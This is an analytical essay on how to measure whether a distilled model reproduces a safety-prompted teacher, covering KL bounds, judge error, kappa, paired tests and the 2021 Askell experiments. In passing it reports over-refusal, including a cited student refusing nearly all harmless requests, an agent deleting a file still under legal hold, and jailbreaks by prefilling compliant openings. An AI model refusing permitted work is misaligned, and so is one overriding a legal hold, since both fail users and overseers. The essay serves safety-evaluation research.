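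Per-token KL values well above 0.02 are common in practice, judging by two studies outside safety. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared a reasoning model with the same model given extra context and found a mean of 0.076 nats per token. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), training a vision-language model on questions about charts lowered its reverse KL to the teacher from 0.47 to 0.23 nats per token. At roughly 128 tokens per question, the remaining KL was about 30 nats per question. Pinsker's inequality guarantees violation rates within one percentage point of each other only if the KL over the whole answer is at most 0.0002 nats, or a millionth of a nat per token over 200 tokens.

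A developer can't tell from the total whether such students behave badly, because the 4 nats might come entirely from word choice. In the one chart answer that *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* examines token by token, the largest remaining difference after training was in wording.

An average over requests can hide a large difference on one topic. If the models agree perfectly on 99 requests and differ by 2 nats on the hundredth, the average KL is 0.02 nats, but the violation rates on that request could differ by as much as 93 percentage points. Also, a KL computed with a remainder category is never higher than the true KL and may be lower, so using it in the bound can produce a guarantee that doesn't hold.

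### Where in the answer the divergence lies

Looking at individual positions and words is more informative than the total. Fu and colleagues did this for Qwen3-0.6B, using 500 harmful prompts, half plain requests and half adversarial. The base model answered each prompt without a safety prompt. They then measured the symmetric KL on those fixed answers between a safety-prompted teacher and three models: the base model, an off-policy student and an on-policy student. For each model, they averaged the KL at each position over the first 512 tokens.

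For the base model, the divergence peaks within the first 10 tokens and fades after about 30. It is largest where the base model wrote words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", or formatting that starts a structured document, such as "Title" or the asterisks for bold type.

Such words tend to come early, where the KL is high anyway, so Fu and colleagues separated the effect of the word from the effect of its position. For each word, they calculated the average KL at the positions where it occurs and subtracted that from the word's own average. Most of the divergence remained, so position alone doesn't explain it.

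The two students differ from the base model in different ways:

- **Off-policy student:** The KL stays elevated along the whole answer, including the first few tokens. This student moved closer to the teacher on several of the opening words, but much less so on the formatting and on variant spellings of the same openings.
- **On-policy student:** The KL is lower in the early window, and the student matches the teacher better on both the opening words and the formatting.

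On this evidence, the on-policy student copies the teacher more faithfully at the point where an answer turns towards refusal or compliance. But the comparison favors it in several ways. It was trained to minimize the same symmetric KL to the same kind of teacher, whereas the off-policy student was trained to predict filtered answers. The 500 prompts also came from the dataset used to train both students, so the curves show how well each student fits familiar material rather than held-out prompts. The word comparison covers the ten words with the highest KL for the base model. Some of these will have ranked that high partly by chance, and their KL would tend to be lower for any other model. Fu and colleagues plot the curves without giving average values, and for one small model, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

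The early peak fits older evidence. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions without safety training on 330 harmful answers, and also found that the KL was much higher in the first few tokens than later. They showed that these tokens can strongly affect the rest of the answer. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when they forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

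An early peak isn't necessarily specific to safety. *Less is More* (2026) found high KL at early positions in on-policy distillation for general tasks, where both models also spread probability across many possible next tokens. Any answer can begin in many ways, and any kind of prompt might change which are likely. Fu and colleagues analyzed only harmful requests, so repeating their analysis on harmless ones would show how much of the peak is specific to refusing.

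The early peak in KL isn't universal either. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with rewards for verifiably good answers. The trained models' KL from their untrained versions stays high throughout the answer on safety data but low on general data. Measuring only the first 30 tokens could therefore miss safety-relevant differences.

The low KL later in the answer can also be misleading. By token 200 of a harmful answer, teacher and student may agree simply because both are continuing it, in which case the student is faithfully matching a teacher that has stopped following its policy. Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models that almost never gave harmful answers did so more than half the time once enough of a harmful answer was already in place. *EOPSA* similarly reports that prompted teachers become much less likely to end an answer safely as its harmful opening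 gets longer.

### Correlating likelihoods, an earlier approach

In 2024, Bhargava and colleagues compared distributions another way. They distilled a prompt telling the model to always be sad, then generated answers to questions not used in training. For each answer, they compared the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability a model gives the whole text) under the prompted model and under the student. In the paper's text, r² rises from −16.24 before distillation to 0.96 afterwards, but in the caption of the figure showing the same result, it rises from 0.69 to 0.98.

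The paper does not explain the difference, but r² can mean either the square of a correlation, which can't be negative, or the coefficient of determination, which can. The coefficient of determination measures how well one set of numbers predicts the other, and it is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average. The text may use the coefficient of determination and the caption the squared correlation, but the difference could also be a mistake.

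The coefficient of determination measures fidelity better than correlation does. If the student gave every answer a log-likelihood exactly 20 nats lower than the teacher did, the correlation would still be perfect. Longer texts are also less likely under any model, so answers of varying length will produce a fairly high correlation between almost any two models. The caption's 0.69 for a model that had not yet learned the prompt may be an example. Even the 0.98 after distillation shows mainly that the two models rank texts in a similar order. It puts no upper bound on how often the student would break a rule that the teacher follows.

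## Measuring violations, refusals and case-by-case agreement

To measure how often a student breaks the policy, a developer gives the student and teacher the same held-out prompts, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each answer. The violation rate is the share of harmful prompts on which a model breaks the policy, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Comparing the labels prompt by prompt shows whether the two models fail in the same cases.

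### Test prompts

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 harmful requests for *HarmBench*, 400 in text only and 110 with an image. They had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. The set therefore tests a blend of four companies' rules, not any one developer's policy. For instance, it has no category for medical advice, so a developer whose policy restricts medical advice needs extra prompts for that rule, and ideally for every other rule too.

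*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) deals with answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful. Its test set, StrongREJECT, consists of requests that a model can satisfy only with specific harmful information, and its judge scores how useful the answer is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions. The judge must decide whether the model refused, then rate how convincing and how specific the answer was on scales from 1 to 5, giving the higher score when in doubt. Graded scores help measure fidelity because a yes-or-no scale would not distinguish a teacher that gives a vague outline from a student that gives full instructions.

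WildJailbreak supplies disguised harmful requests and the harmless ones that Fu and colleagues call WildBenign. *XSTest* (2023) goes further in testing over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types, whose wording can sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Another 200 prompts are safe questions with small edits that make them unsafe, such as replacing the Python process with a person. Without these unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. A student that had learned to refuse prompts containing certain words instead of following the policy might do well on HarmBench but would do badly on the safe questions.

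The measured success rate of jailbreaks also depends on whether attempts or requests are counted. Fu and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter student by putting each harmful request into 113 jailbreak templates and sampling three answers per template, for 339 attempts per request. On average, 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded for 61.6% of the requests. Either figure can be useful, as long as teacher and student face the same number of attempts.

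The teacher and student also need the same limit on answer length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this limit could move attack success rates by up to 30% under older scoring methods that searched for set phrases, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. A student that reasons for longer than its teacher could hit the limit before it reaches the harmful part of its answer.

Some papers combine violations and over-refusals into a single score, which can hide that one fell while the other rose. Fu and colleagues average three measures of harm and two of over-refusal, so harm gets more weight. In one comparison, a variant with 3.6 points less harm and 3.8 points more over-refusal scored slightly better overall.

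### Judges and their errors

Llama Guard would label a needless refusal as safe, so measuring over-refusal requires a model that can detect refusals. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a model that labels whether a request is harmful, and whether the answer is harmful or a refusal, as separate labels. Fu and colleagues use Llama Guard to measure harm and WildGuard to measure over-refusal.

Every judge makes mistakes, and their effect on a comparison depends on whether they fall equally on both models. Let v be a model's true violation rate, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

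s·v + f·(1 − v) = f + (s − f)·v

If s and f are the same for teacher and student, the measured gap is (s − f) times the true gap, so such errors shrink a gap but don't create one.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, gives realistic error rates for a judge. Annotators labeled 500 answers without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers (13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). With this judge, a teacher that violates the policy on 1% of prompts would have a measured violation rate of 14.5%, and a student that violates it on 5% would have a measured rate of 17.9%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.4, but the student, which violates the policy five times as often as the teacher, would appear to do so less than 25% more often. The share of the gap closed would be unaffected,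 because f and the factor (s − f) cancel out of the ratio.

A comparison of two models is less reliable if the judge is more accurate on one than on the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with human labels on answers to HarmBench requests. On requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because the sample had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

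Those figures make judges look less accurate than they usually are. The human labels cover only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Some of the answers also came from an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. The labels also can't be used to count the violations that the first judge missed. But the difference between the two models is still a concern for anyone comparing a teacher with a student.

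A teacher and its student are more alike than Llama and Gemma are, but their wording may still differ because only the teacher has the policy in its context and might refer to it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge might therefore overrate the safety of a student that learned its teacher's apologies but not its refusals.

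An automatic judge's error can be as large as the gap a developer wants to measure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, had models write their own safety guidelines and then trained them to behave the same way without the guidelines. Their WildJailbreak score averages how often a model avoids unsafe answers and how often it avoids over-refusing. The prompted model beat the unprompted student by 9.3 points at 8 billion parameters and by 6.7 at 14 billion. When people rescored the students' answers, their scores differed from the automatic ones by 6.9 points on average.

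Using the same judge to filter the training data and evaluate the student can hide all of the student's violations. Suppose the teacher violates the policy on 8% of harmful prompts, and the judge misses the quarter of those violations that are framed as fiction. Out of 100 answers, the filter removes 6 violations and keeps 94 answers, including the 2 violations framed as fiction. A student that perfectly reproduces the remaining answers violates the policy 2.1% of the time, but the judge measures a violation rate of 0% for the student and 6% for the teacher.

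Mazeika and colleagues warn against testing a method on the same metric it optimizes, and recommend using classifiers that played no part in its development. Fu and colleagues switched judges for one set of tests, scoring adaptive jailbreaks with HarmBench's classifier.

Having several judges vote gives limited protection against labeling errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. A better check is to have people label some of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should start with the prompts on which the judge gave teacher and student different labels, because the measured gap depends entirely on these, and then label a random sample of the rest.

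### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement is the share of prompts on which teacher and student make the same decision. Suppose each violates the policy on 5% of 1,000 harmful prompts, but never on the same ones:

| | Student violates | Student doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher violates** | 0 | 50 |
| **Teacher doesn't** | 50 | 900 |

The violation rates are identical and agreement is 90%. That sounds high, but two models with these rates can't agree any less. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if the models had the same rates but failed independently:

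κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the models shared 25 of their 50 violations, agreement would rise from 90% to 95% and kappa from about −0.05 to 0.47.

The correction also matters with real data. Larsen had two judges sort the same answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers. They agreed on 89.1%, but kappa was only 0.62, because they would have agreed on about 71% by chance.

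Kappa can mislead when a developer pools harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose there are 500 of each, and each model makes the wrong decision on 5% of each kind, again never on the same prompts. The models still agree on whether to refuse 90% of the time. But each model now refuses half of all prompts, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.80. Kappa is high only because both models can usually tell a harmful request from a harmless one, even though they share none of their errors. Calculating kappa separately for each kind of prompt is safer.

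Kappa also works poorly when violations are very rare. If the teacher has no violations and the student has any, kappa is exactly 0, however few the student has. If neither has any, kappa is undefined. Reporting the four counts in the table avoids both problems, and readers can calculate the other measures from them.

Measuring text similarity doesn't replace measuring whether the teacher and student make the same decisions. Ramesh and colleagues measured fidelity by the overlap in wording between the teacher's and student's answers, and found that a measure based on sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, gave almost the same ranking. But under a safety policy, answers with similar wording can make opposite decisions, as with "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that", which share nearly all their words.

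Published studies seldom report case-by-case agreement between teacher and student. Ye and colleagues; *When Context Returns*; Wu and colleagues; Wang, Zhu and colleagues; and Fu and colleagues all train an unprompted student on a safety-prompted teacher. All but Fu and colleagues report results for the prompted model and the unprompted student on the same test set, though in Ye and colleagues and *When Context Returns* the task is to classify statements, not to refuse requests. Fu and colleagues leave the prompted teacher out of their main results and give only its flip rates and a chart for HarmBench. All five studies compare overall rates, and none appears to report how often teacher and student made the same decision.

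### The teacher's agreement with itself

Even a perfect copy may not reach 100% agreement, because a teacher that samples its answers doesn't always make the same decision twice. If it violates the policy on prompt i with probability p_i, two of its answers get the same label with probability

p_i² + (1 − p_i)²

The average over all prompts is the teacher's self-agreement. A student with exactly the same probabilities would agree with the teacher at this rate on average, so this is the ceiling to compare the actual student with.

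The teacher's self-agreement can change the verdict on the two models that each violate the policy on 5% of prompts and agree on 90%. If the teacher fails on the same 50 prompts every time, its self-agreement is 100% and the student is a poor copy. But if the teacher has a 5% chance of failing on each prompt, its self-agreement is 90.5% and its kappa with itself is 0. The student's 90% is then about what a perfect copy would score. The developer has to run the teacher at least twice on each prompt to tell these cases apart.

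In Larsen's data, which include five answers to each harmful prompt, the most common label accounted for 97.7% of answers at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1, averaged over four models. Two answers from the same model would therefore get the same label on roughly 95% to 97% of prompts at temperature 0 and 88% to 92% at temperature 1, which is a rough estimate of the ceiling. The judge causes some of the variation. For one model, 81 prompts got inconsistent labels at temperature 0, at least 9 of them because of the judge alone.

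The ceiling also depends on the topic. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. By this measure, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A student could therefore copy its teacher's copyright and self-harm rules equally faithfully and still agree with the teacher much less often on copyright requests. Larsen's models had no safety policy in their prompts, so a developer would need to measure the prompted teacher's self-agreement directly.

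A student can agree with the teacher more often than the teacher agrees with itself. If the teacher violates the policy 10% of the time on some prompt, its self-agreement there is 82%, but a student that never violates the policy would match it 90% of the time. Agreement above the teacher's self-agreement therefore means that the student is more predictable than the teacher, which doesn't make it a better copy.

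Teacher and student can also disagree for reasons other than randomness. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often the two gave the same top answer, as Stanton and colleagues had done with image classifiers. Agreement was always below 100%, even in self-distillation, where both models have the same design. Picking the top answer involves no sampling, so the disagreements reflected real differences between the models.

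### Testing the difference

Since both models answer the same prompts, only those on which they differ affect the gap in rates. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the student violates the policy, c the number on which only the teacher does, and n the total. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether b and c differ by more than the numbers of heads and tails typically would in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the teacher violates the policy on 50 of 1,000 prompts and the student on 65, with 45 in common. Then only the student violates it on 20 prompts (b), and only the teacher on 5 (c). A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 0.4% of the time. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would double the standard error of the difference in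 violation rates, from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

A developer who finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the models are equivalent. Suppose the teacher violates the policy on two of 100 prompts and the student on five, with one prompt in common. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.38, but the 95% confidence interval for the student's violation rate minus the teacher's runs from about −1.3 to 7.3 percentage points, so the student could be much less safe. Using fewer prompts makes a real difference harder to detect.

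A non-inferiority test presumes that the student is unacceptably worse than its teacher until the data show otherwise. Before testing, the developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable increase in violations. The student passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below the margin. This suits a question about safety, since a student that violates the policy less than its teacher also passes. For fidelity, a safer student is also a mismatch, so the whole interval should lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

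How many prompts this takes depends on how often the models disagree. If they are equally safe and differ on a fraction d of prompts, then for a 90% chance of passing with margin δ the developer needs about

n ≈ 10.5 · d / δ²

If the two models disagree on 4% of prompts, a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 1,050 prompts, and a margin of 1 point requires about 4,200. HarmBench's 400 text requests would only be enough for a margin of about 3.2 points.

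The standard error formula gives zero when neither model violates the policy in any trial, which understates the uncertainty. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, so zero violations in 300 trials is still consistent with a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, a million harmful requests would produce about 10,000 forbidden answers.

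Published results of zero violations also need an upper limit. Fu and colleagues tested 159 requests with an attack that starts the model's reasoning with a compliant phrase, and they report that two of their students resisted every attempt. The upper limit on each student's failure rate is about 1.9%. This is based on the 159 requests rather than the 477 attempts, because the three attempts at each request aren't independent. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

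### Preset margins in practice

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of margins and of a limit on the teacher's violations. It studies agents that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out a cloud model's requests, such as a request to delete a file. After correctly deleting a file whose legal hold had ended, agents became more likely to delete another that was still on hold. Tian and colleagues trained eleven affected models on the decisions of Qwen3.8-27B, which rarely made this mistake.

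This is not context distillation, as Tian and colleagues also point out, because the teacher is a separate model rather than the student with a policy added, and the student keeps its usual prompt. Their statistical method is still a useful example because they fixed the design and analysis of each confirmatory test in a time-stamped record before collecting its data. They also detected violations by reading the agent's commands directly, which avoids judge error for this kind of task.

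The check for side effects allowed a loss of up to 5 points on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 4 on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) and 5 on XSTest. A student passed a test if the upper end of the 95% interval for its loss was below the limit. All eleven students passed on MMLU-Pro and XSTest.

The results for one student, GLM-4.7-Flash, show how this differs from a significance test. On MMLU-Pro it lost 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.6. The loss is statistically significant, but the student passed because the whole interval is below the 4-point margin. On IFEval it lost 4.1 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 7.6. Tian and colleagues call this result inconclusive because the interval extends past the IFEval margin, even though the estimate is within it.

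All these comparisons are between a student and its own untrained version, so they don't measure fidelity. For context distillation, a developer would compare the student with the prompted teacher instead. A margin of 5 points would also be too generous for violations, since a student could fail on almost 6% of prompts when its teacher fails on 1%. Tian and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 5% chance of releasing a restricted item on each request is more likely than not to release at least one after 14 requests.

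They also would train a student only if the teacher violated the policy on at most 19 of 384 restricted items in the training material, or 4.9%. This is a sensible check before distilling any teacher, but it limits only the observed rate. A teacher with exactly 19 violations could have a true rate above 7%.

### From counts to a verdict

In an invented example, a developer tests a student on 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and sets three conditions beforehand. The student's violation rate may exceed the teacher's by at most 2 points and its over-refusal rate by at most 3. On harmful prompts, its agreement with the teacher may fall at most 2 points short of the teacher's self-agreement. The whole 95% interval has to meet each condition. The base model violates the policy on 40% of the harmful prompts, and the other results are:

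| | Both models | Only teacher | Only student | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations, harmful prompts** | 30 | 20 | 24 | 926 |
| **Refusals, harmless prompts** | 15 | 5 | 26 | 454 |

People who don't know which model wrote each answer check the labels on all the disagreements and on a sample of the other prompts, and find no errors.

The teacher's violation rate is 5.0% and the student's is 5.4%. The student closed 99% of the gap. The difference of 0.4 points has an interval from −0.9 to 1.7, so the student meets the first condition. The interval also lies above −2, so the two violation rates are equivalent within the margin.

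Over-refusal is 4.0% for the teacher and 8.2% for the student, a difference of 4.2 points with an interval from 2.0 to 6.4. The true increase might still be below 3 points, but the second condition requires evidence that it is, so the student doesn't meet that condition.

On the harmful prompts, the student agrees with the teacher 95.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. A second run of the teacher agrees with the first 98.0% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.79. The student disagrees with the teacher on 44 prompts, and the second run on 20. Twelve prompts are in both groups. Applying the paired formula to the other 40 shows that the student's agreement is 2.4 points lower than the second run's, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.6. The student fails this condition too, and since the interval is above zero, the teacher's randomness doesn't explain the whole difference.

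The student violates the policy about as often as its teacher, but it refuses too much and fails on partly different requests. The developer therefore shouldn't treat it as a replacement for the prompted model, despite the 99% figure. By reading the disagreements, the developer might find that most of the violations unique to the student involve requests split into small steps, and that most of its extra refusals concern medicines. More training on such requests could help, but the next test would need new prompts because the current ones would no longer be held out.

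If the student violates the policy more than its teacher, one possible cause is the exposure bias of off-policy training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that off-policy distillation from a safe teacher could leave a student less robust than ordinary safety training does. Another possible cause is the prompt template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* identifies the student's template as the main cause of lost safety. Distilling with a chat template also weakened the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests.

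Extra refusals can come from the training objective. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that on-policy training on the divergence between whole answers favors openings after which teacher and student already agree. Refusals fit this description because they are short and formulaic. In the paper, a student trained this way refused nearly all harmless requests, while its teacher refused only 17.5%. The teacher was a larger model without a special policy prompt. Training token by token avoided the problem.

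| Pattern | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More violations than the teacher | Off-policy training; an unsuitable template; too few jailbreaks in training | Whether the student recovers when its answer starts with "Sure"; results with another template |
| More refusals than the teacher | An objective that scores whole answers; too few harmless lookalikes in training | Over-refusal by topic; the mix of training prompts |
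| Same rates on different cases | Kinds of request missing from training; a teacher that varies between runs; unequal judge errors | The teacher's self-agreement; human labels on the disagreements |

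## The 2021 experiments and the claim that only small models are hurt

Askell and colleagues ran the first experiments comparing a prompted model with students distilled from one. Their paper is also a source of the claim that prompting and distillation make small models worse but do little harm to large ones. If true, the claim would be a warning to anyone who plans to distill a safety policy into a small model. The 2021 results support the claim for prompting, mostly on coding tasks, but provide very little evidence for it in distilled models.

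### Seven students and one prompt

The experiments used seven language models, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each was trained on 400 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of it Python code, and none was further trained as an assistant. By default, such models continue whatever text they are given, so all of the assistant behavior had to come from the prompt. A policy prompt for a current chat model needs to change less, because the model already holds conversations and refuses many requests.

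Two of the researchers wrote the prompt's fourteen conversations before they had any tests to tune it on. None of the conversations shows a refusal, so any improvement on harmful requests had to come from the model extending the assistant's polite, helpful character to situations the prompt didn't cover.

To make the distillation data, the researchers put the prompt in front of samples of ordinary text. Half came from general pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with the answers labeled as the assistant's. All seven students then learned to match the token probabilities that the prompted 52-billion-parameter model produced on these samples. The researchers did not select the text for harmful requests, whereas the safety studies of 2026 train on such requests directly.

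### How the students compared with prompted models

The first test had about 200 pairs of ready-made answers, roughly 50 pairs each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. The models did not write anything. For each request q, the researchers took a model's choice to be the answer a with the higher score on

I(a, q) = log( P(a|q) / P(a) )

P(a|q) is the probability the model gives the answer after the request, and P(a) is its probability without the request. The score favors answers that fit the request over answers that are simply common. Suppose a stock phrase has a probability of 0.04 after the request and 0.01 without it, while a more specific answer has 0.02 and 0.001. The stock phrase is more likely after the request, but the specific answer scores higher, at log 20 compared with log 4.

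The prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs, including the harmlessness pairs, and larger models did better with it than smaller ones. Askell and colleagues concluded that distillation behaves similarly, but they plot the results as curves and don't give the size of the gap between the prompted and distilled models. The test could not have detected a small gap, since a change in two answers out of 50 moves a category's score by 4 points. Choosing between two finished answers is also easier than writing a safe one.

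Distillation did better on this test than fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. Much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the trained models a short prompt with two example conversations. This suggests that part of what distillation taught the models was how to behave in a conversation, which a couple of examples can also show them.

#### Toxicity

The toxicity test comes closest to measuring how faithfully distillation reproduces safety behavior. The researchers took 1,000 sentence beginnings from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, half of them labeled toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each beginning, and an automatic detector scored the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1.

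Without any intervention, average toxicity rose with model size. On the non-toxic beginnings, prompting and distillation lowered it by nearly the same amount. On the toxic beginnings, both interventions worked better in larger models. The larger drop appeared at the second-largest size, which the paper gives as 12B in some places and 13B in others. There too, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones.

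However, the base models got only the beginning of the sentence, while the prompted and distilled models got a user's request to complete the sentence with something non-toxic, followed by the start of a reply promising a non-harmful completion. The distilled models therefore still had a safety instruction in their context, even without the fourteen conversations.

The prompted and distilled models both got this explicit request for non-toxic text, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. But the request could pull both towards the same level of toxicity and hide a difference that would show up without it. The drop from the base models is also hard to interpret, because some of it may be due to the request and not to distillation. Running the base models with the same request would have separated the two effects.

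Askell and colleagues did notice that, after completing the sentence, the prompted and distilled models often went on to write the user's next message, typically a cheerful thank-you. These thank-yous lowered the toxicity scores by more than prompting or distillation did, so the researchers blocked the tokens that start a user's message. Such extra text could also distort a comparison between teacher and student if one of them writes past the end of its answer more often than the other.

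#### Human preference

For the last comparison, contractors talked with two models at once and were told to pick the more helpful and honest reply to each message. The instructions did not mention harmlessness. The table shows how often contractors preferred each of two alternatives to the fully prompted model of the same size.

| Alternative | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, no prompt | 46% | 46% |
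| Original model, one example conversation in the prompt | 44% | 47% |

By these figures, contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one 54% of the time, although the paper's text gives about 53%. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation made the model somewhat worse. They collected about 6,000 comparisons over 14 pairings but don't give the number for each. If each distilled model had the average of about 430, the 95% interval for how often contractors preferred it would be roughly 41% to 51%. Combining the two sizes narrows this to about 43% to 49%. The true intervals are wider because each conversation supplied several comparisons, which aren't independent.

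The same contractors preferred the prompted 52B model to the prompted 13B model only 55% of the time. By their judgment, the seemingly small loss from distilling the prompt was about the same as the loss from switching to a model a quarter of the size. The researchers suspected that the contractors, who had little training and an incentive to finish quickly, were missing real differences between the two sizes. The contractors may have missed differences between prompted and distilled models for the same reason.

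Prompting with a single example conversation also did about as well as distillation. The researchers used this short prompt as the baseline because a model with no prompt would rarely keep to the format of a conversation. If the fully prompted model's rate against itself is taken as 50%, distillation closed 33% of the gap between the short prompt and the full one at 13B and −33% at 52B, where it did worse than the short prompt. Neither figure means much, because the full prompt's advantage over the short one was only 6 points at 13B and 3 points at 52B.

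### Where the small-model claim comes from

A summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, gives the claim in its plainest form. *[Linkpost] A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports that distillation "helps larger models and hurts smaller models" on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The paper itself says that the prompt may confuse smaller models but doesn't affect larger ones much. Four sets of results bear on the claim, and only some of them include distilled models:

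| Test | Compared with the base models | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval and QuixBugs) | Prompted models only | Much worse | Better |
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | Prompted and distilled models | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| TruthfulQA, corrected | Distilled models only | No effect stated | Slightly better |
| Most toxic continuation, toxic beginnings | Prompted and distilled models | Worse | Better |

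The clearest case of harm to small models comes from a coding test of the prompt. The researchers took versions of their models with extra training on Python and tested them with and without the prompt's fourteen conversations. The smaller models wrote working code much less often with the prompt, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. The researchers did not report a coding result for distilled models.

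The prompted runs also differed in wording. They presented each problem as a user's request and began the assistant's reply with a claim that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. Some of the larger models' improvement may come from that claim, since it should make correct code a more likely continuation.

Distilled students may not inherit the small models' drop in performance. If a small model codes badly because the prompt's thousands of words of unrelated conversation interfere, a distilled student avoids the problem by running without the prompt. A student could still learn the bad coding by copying a small prompted model, but the students in the 2021 experiments copied the 52B model, and the prompt did not make models of that size worse at coding.

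On Lambada, prompting and distillation both caused a small loss that depended little on model size. As accuracy rises, a constant loss matters less relative to accuracy, as the forum summary points out, but more relative to the error rate. A loss of 2 points raises the error rate of a model with 40% accuracy from 60% to 62%, an increase of about 3%. For a model with 80% accuracy, the error rate rises from 20% to 22%, an increase of 10%.

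Lambada is also sensitive to formatting. Changes in spacing and punctuation moved the scores much more than the prompt did. The prompted runs again had extra wording, this time a user asking for a story, which may explain part of the small loss.

#### The TruthfulQA correction

TruthfulQA was designed so that larger models would do worse, because they have learned more of the misconceptions that people write down. Askell and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, in which the official method takes the answer with the highest total probability as the model's choice.

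The third version of the paper includes a footnote saying that an earlier version had mistakenly used a very non-standard formulation of the task. TruthfulQA's own authors had pointed out the error. The two accounts now available differ as follows:

- **The forum summary:** Without distillation, accuracy falls as models get larger. With distillation, it rises. Distillation hurts the small models and helps the large ones.
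- **The corrected paper:** On the official measure, distillation slightly improves the largest models. The text doesn't say that it hurts the small ones.

The summary calls the paper "recent", so it probably describes the version with the error. Anyone who cites the summary as evidence of harm to small models is probably citing a result the researchers have since replaced.

The corrected paper is not entirely consistent. Its list of contributions still includes the claim that the prompt seemingly makes larger models more accurate than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, which is stronger than the claim that it slightly improves the largest. A reader who stops at the introduction could therefore get much the same impression as from the forum summary.

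The accuracy figures depend heavily on the scoring method. The corrected paper also reports results with the score used for the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pairs, and these show a similar trend with model size but very different accuracy. The distilled models were also given each question as part of a conversation, while the base models received it in whichever of two formats worked slightly better for them. This choice favored the base models, so it can't explain why distillation improved the largest ones.

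The test compares distilled models with base models, not with prompted ones, so these results don't measure fidelity. The distilled 52B model may have matched its prompted teacher on TruthfulQA or fallen well short of it.

#### Toxicity at its worst

The best evidence that small models became less safe is in the paper's appendix. For each sentence beginning, the researchers also took the toxicity score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, then averaged these maximum scores. On the toxic beginnings, prompting and distillation lowered this average in larger models but raised it in smaller ones. The probability of a continuation scoring above 0.5 followed the same general pattern.

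An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose one model scores 0.2 on all 25 continuations, while another scores 0.1 on 24 of them and 0.9 on the last. The second model has the lower average, 0.13 against 0.20, but its worst continuation is far more toxic. The worst continuation may matter more than the average to a developer whose users can ask the same question many times.

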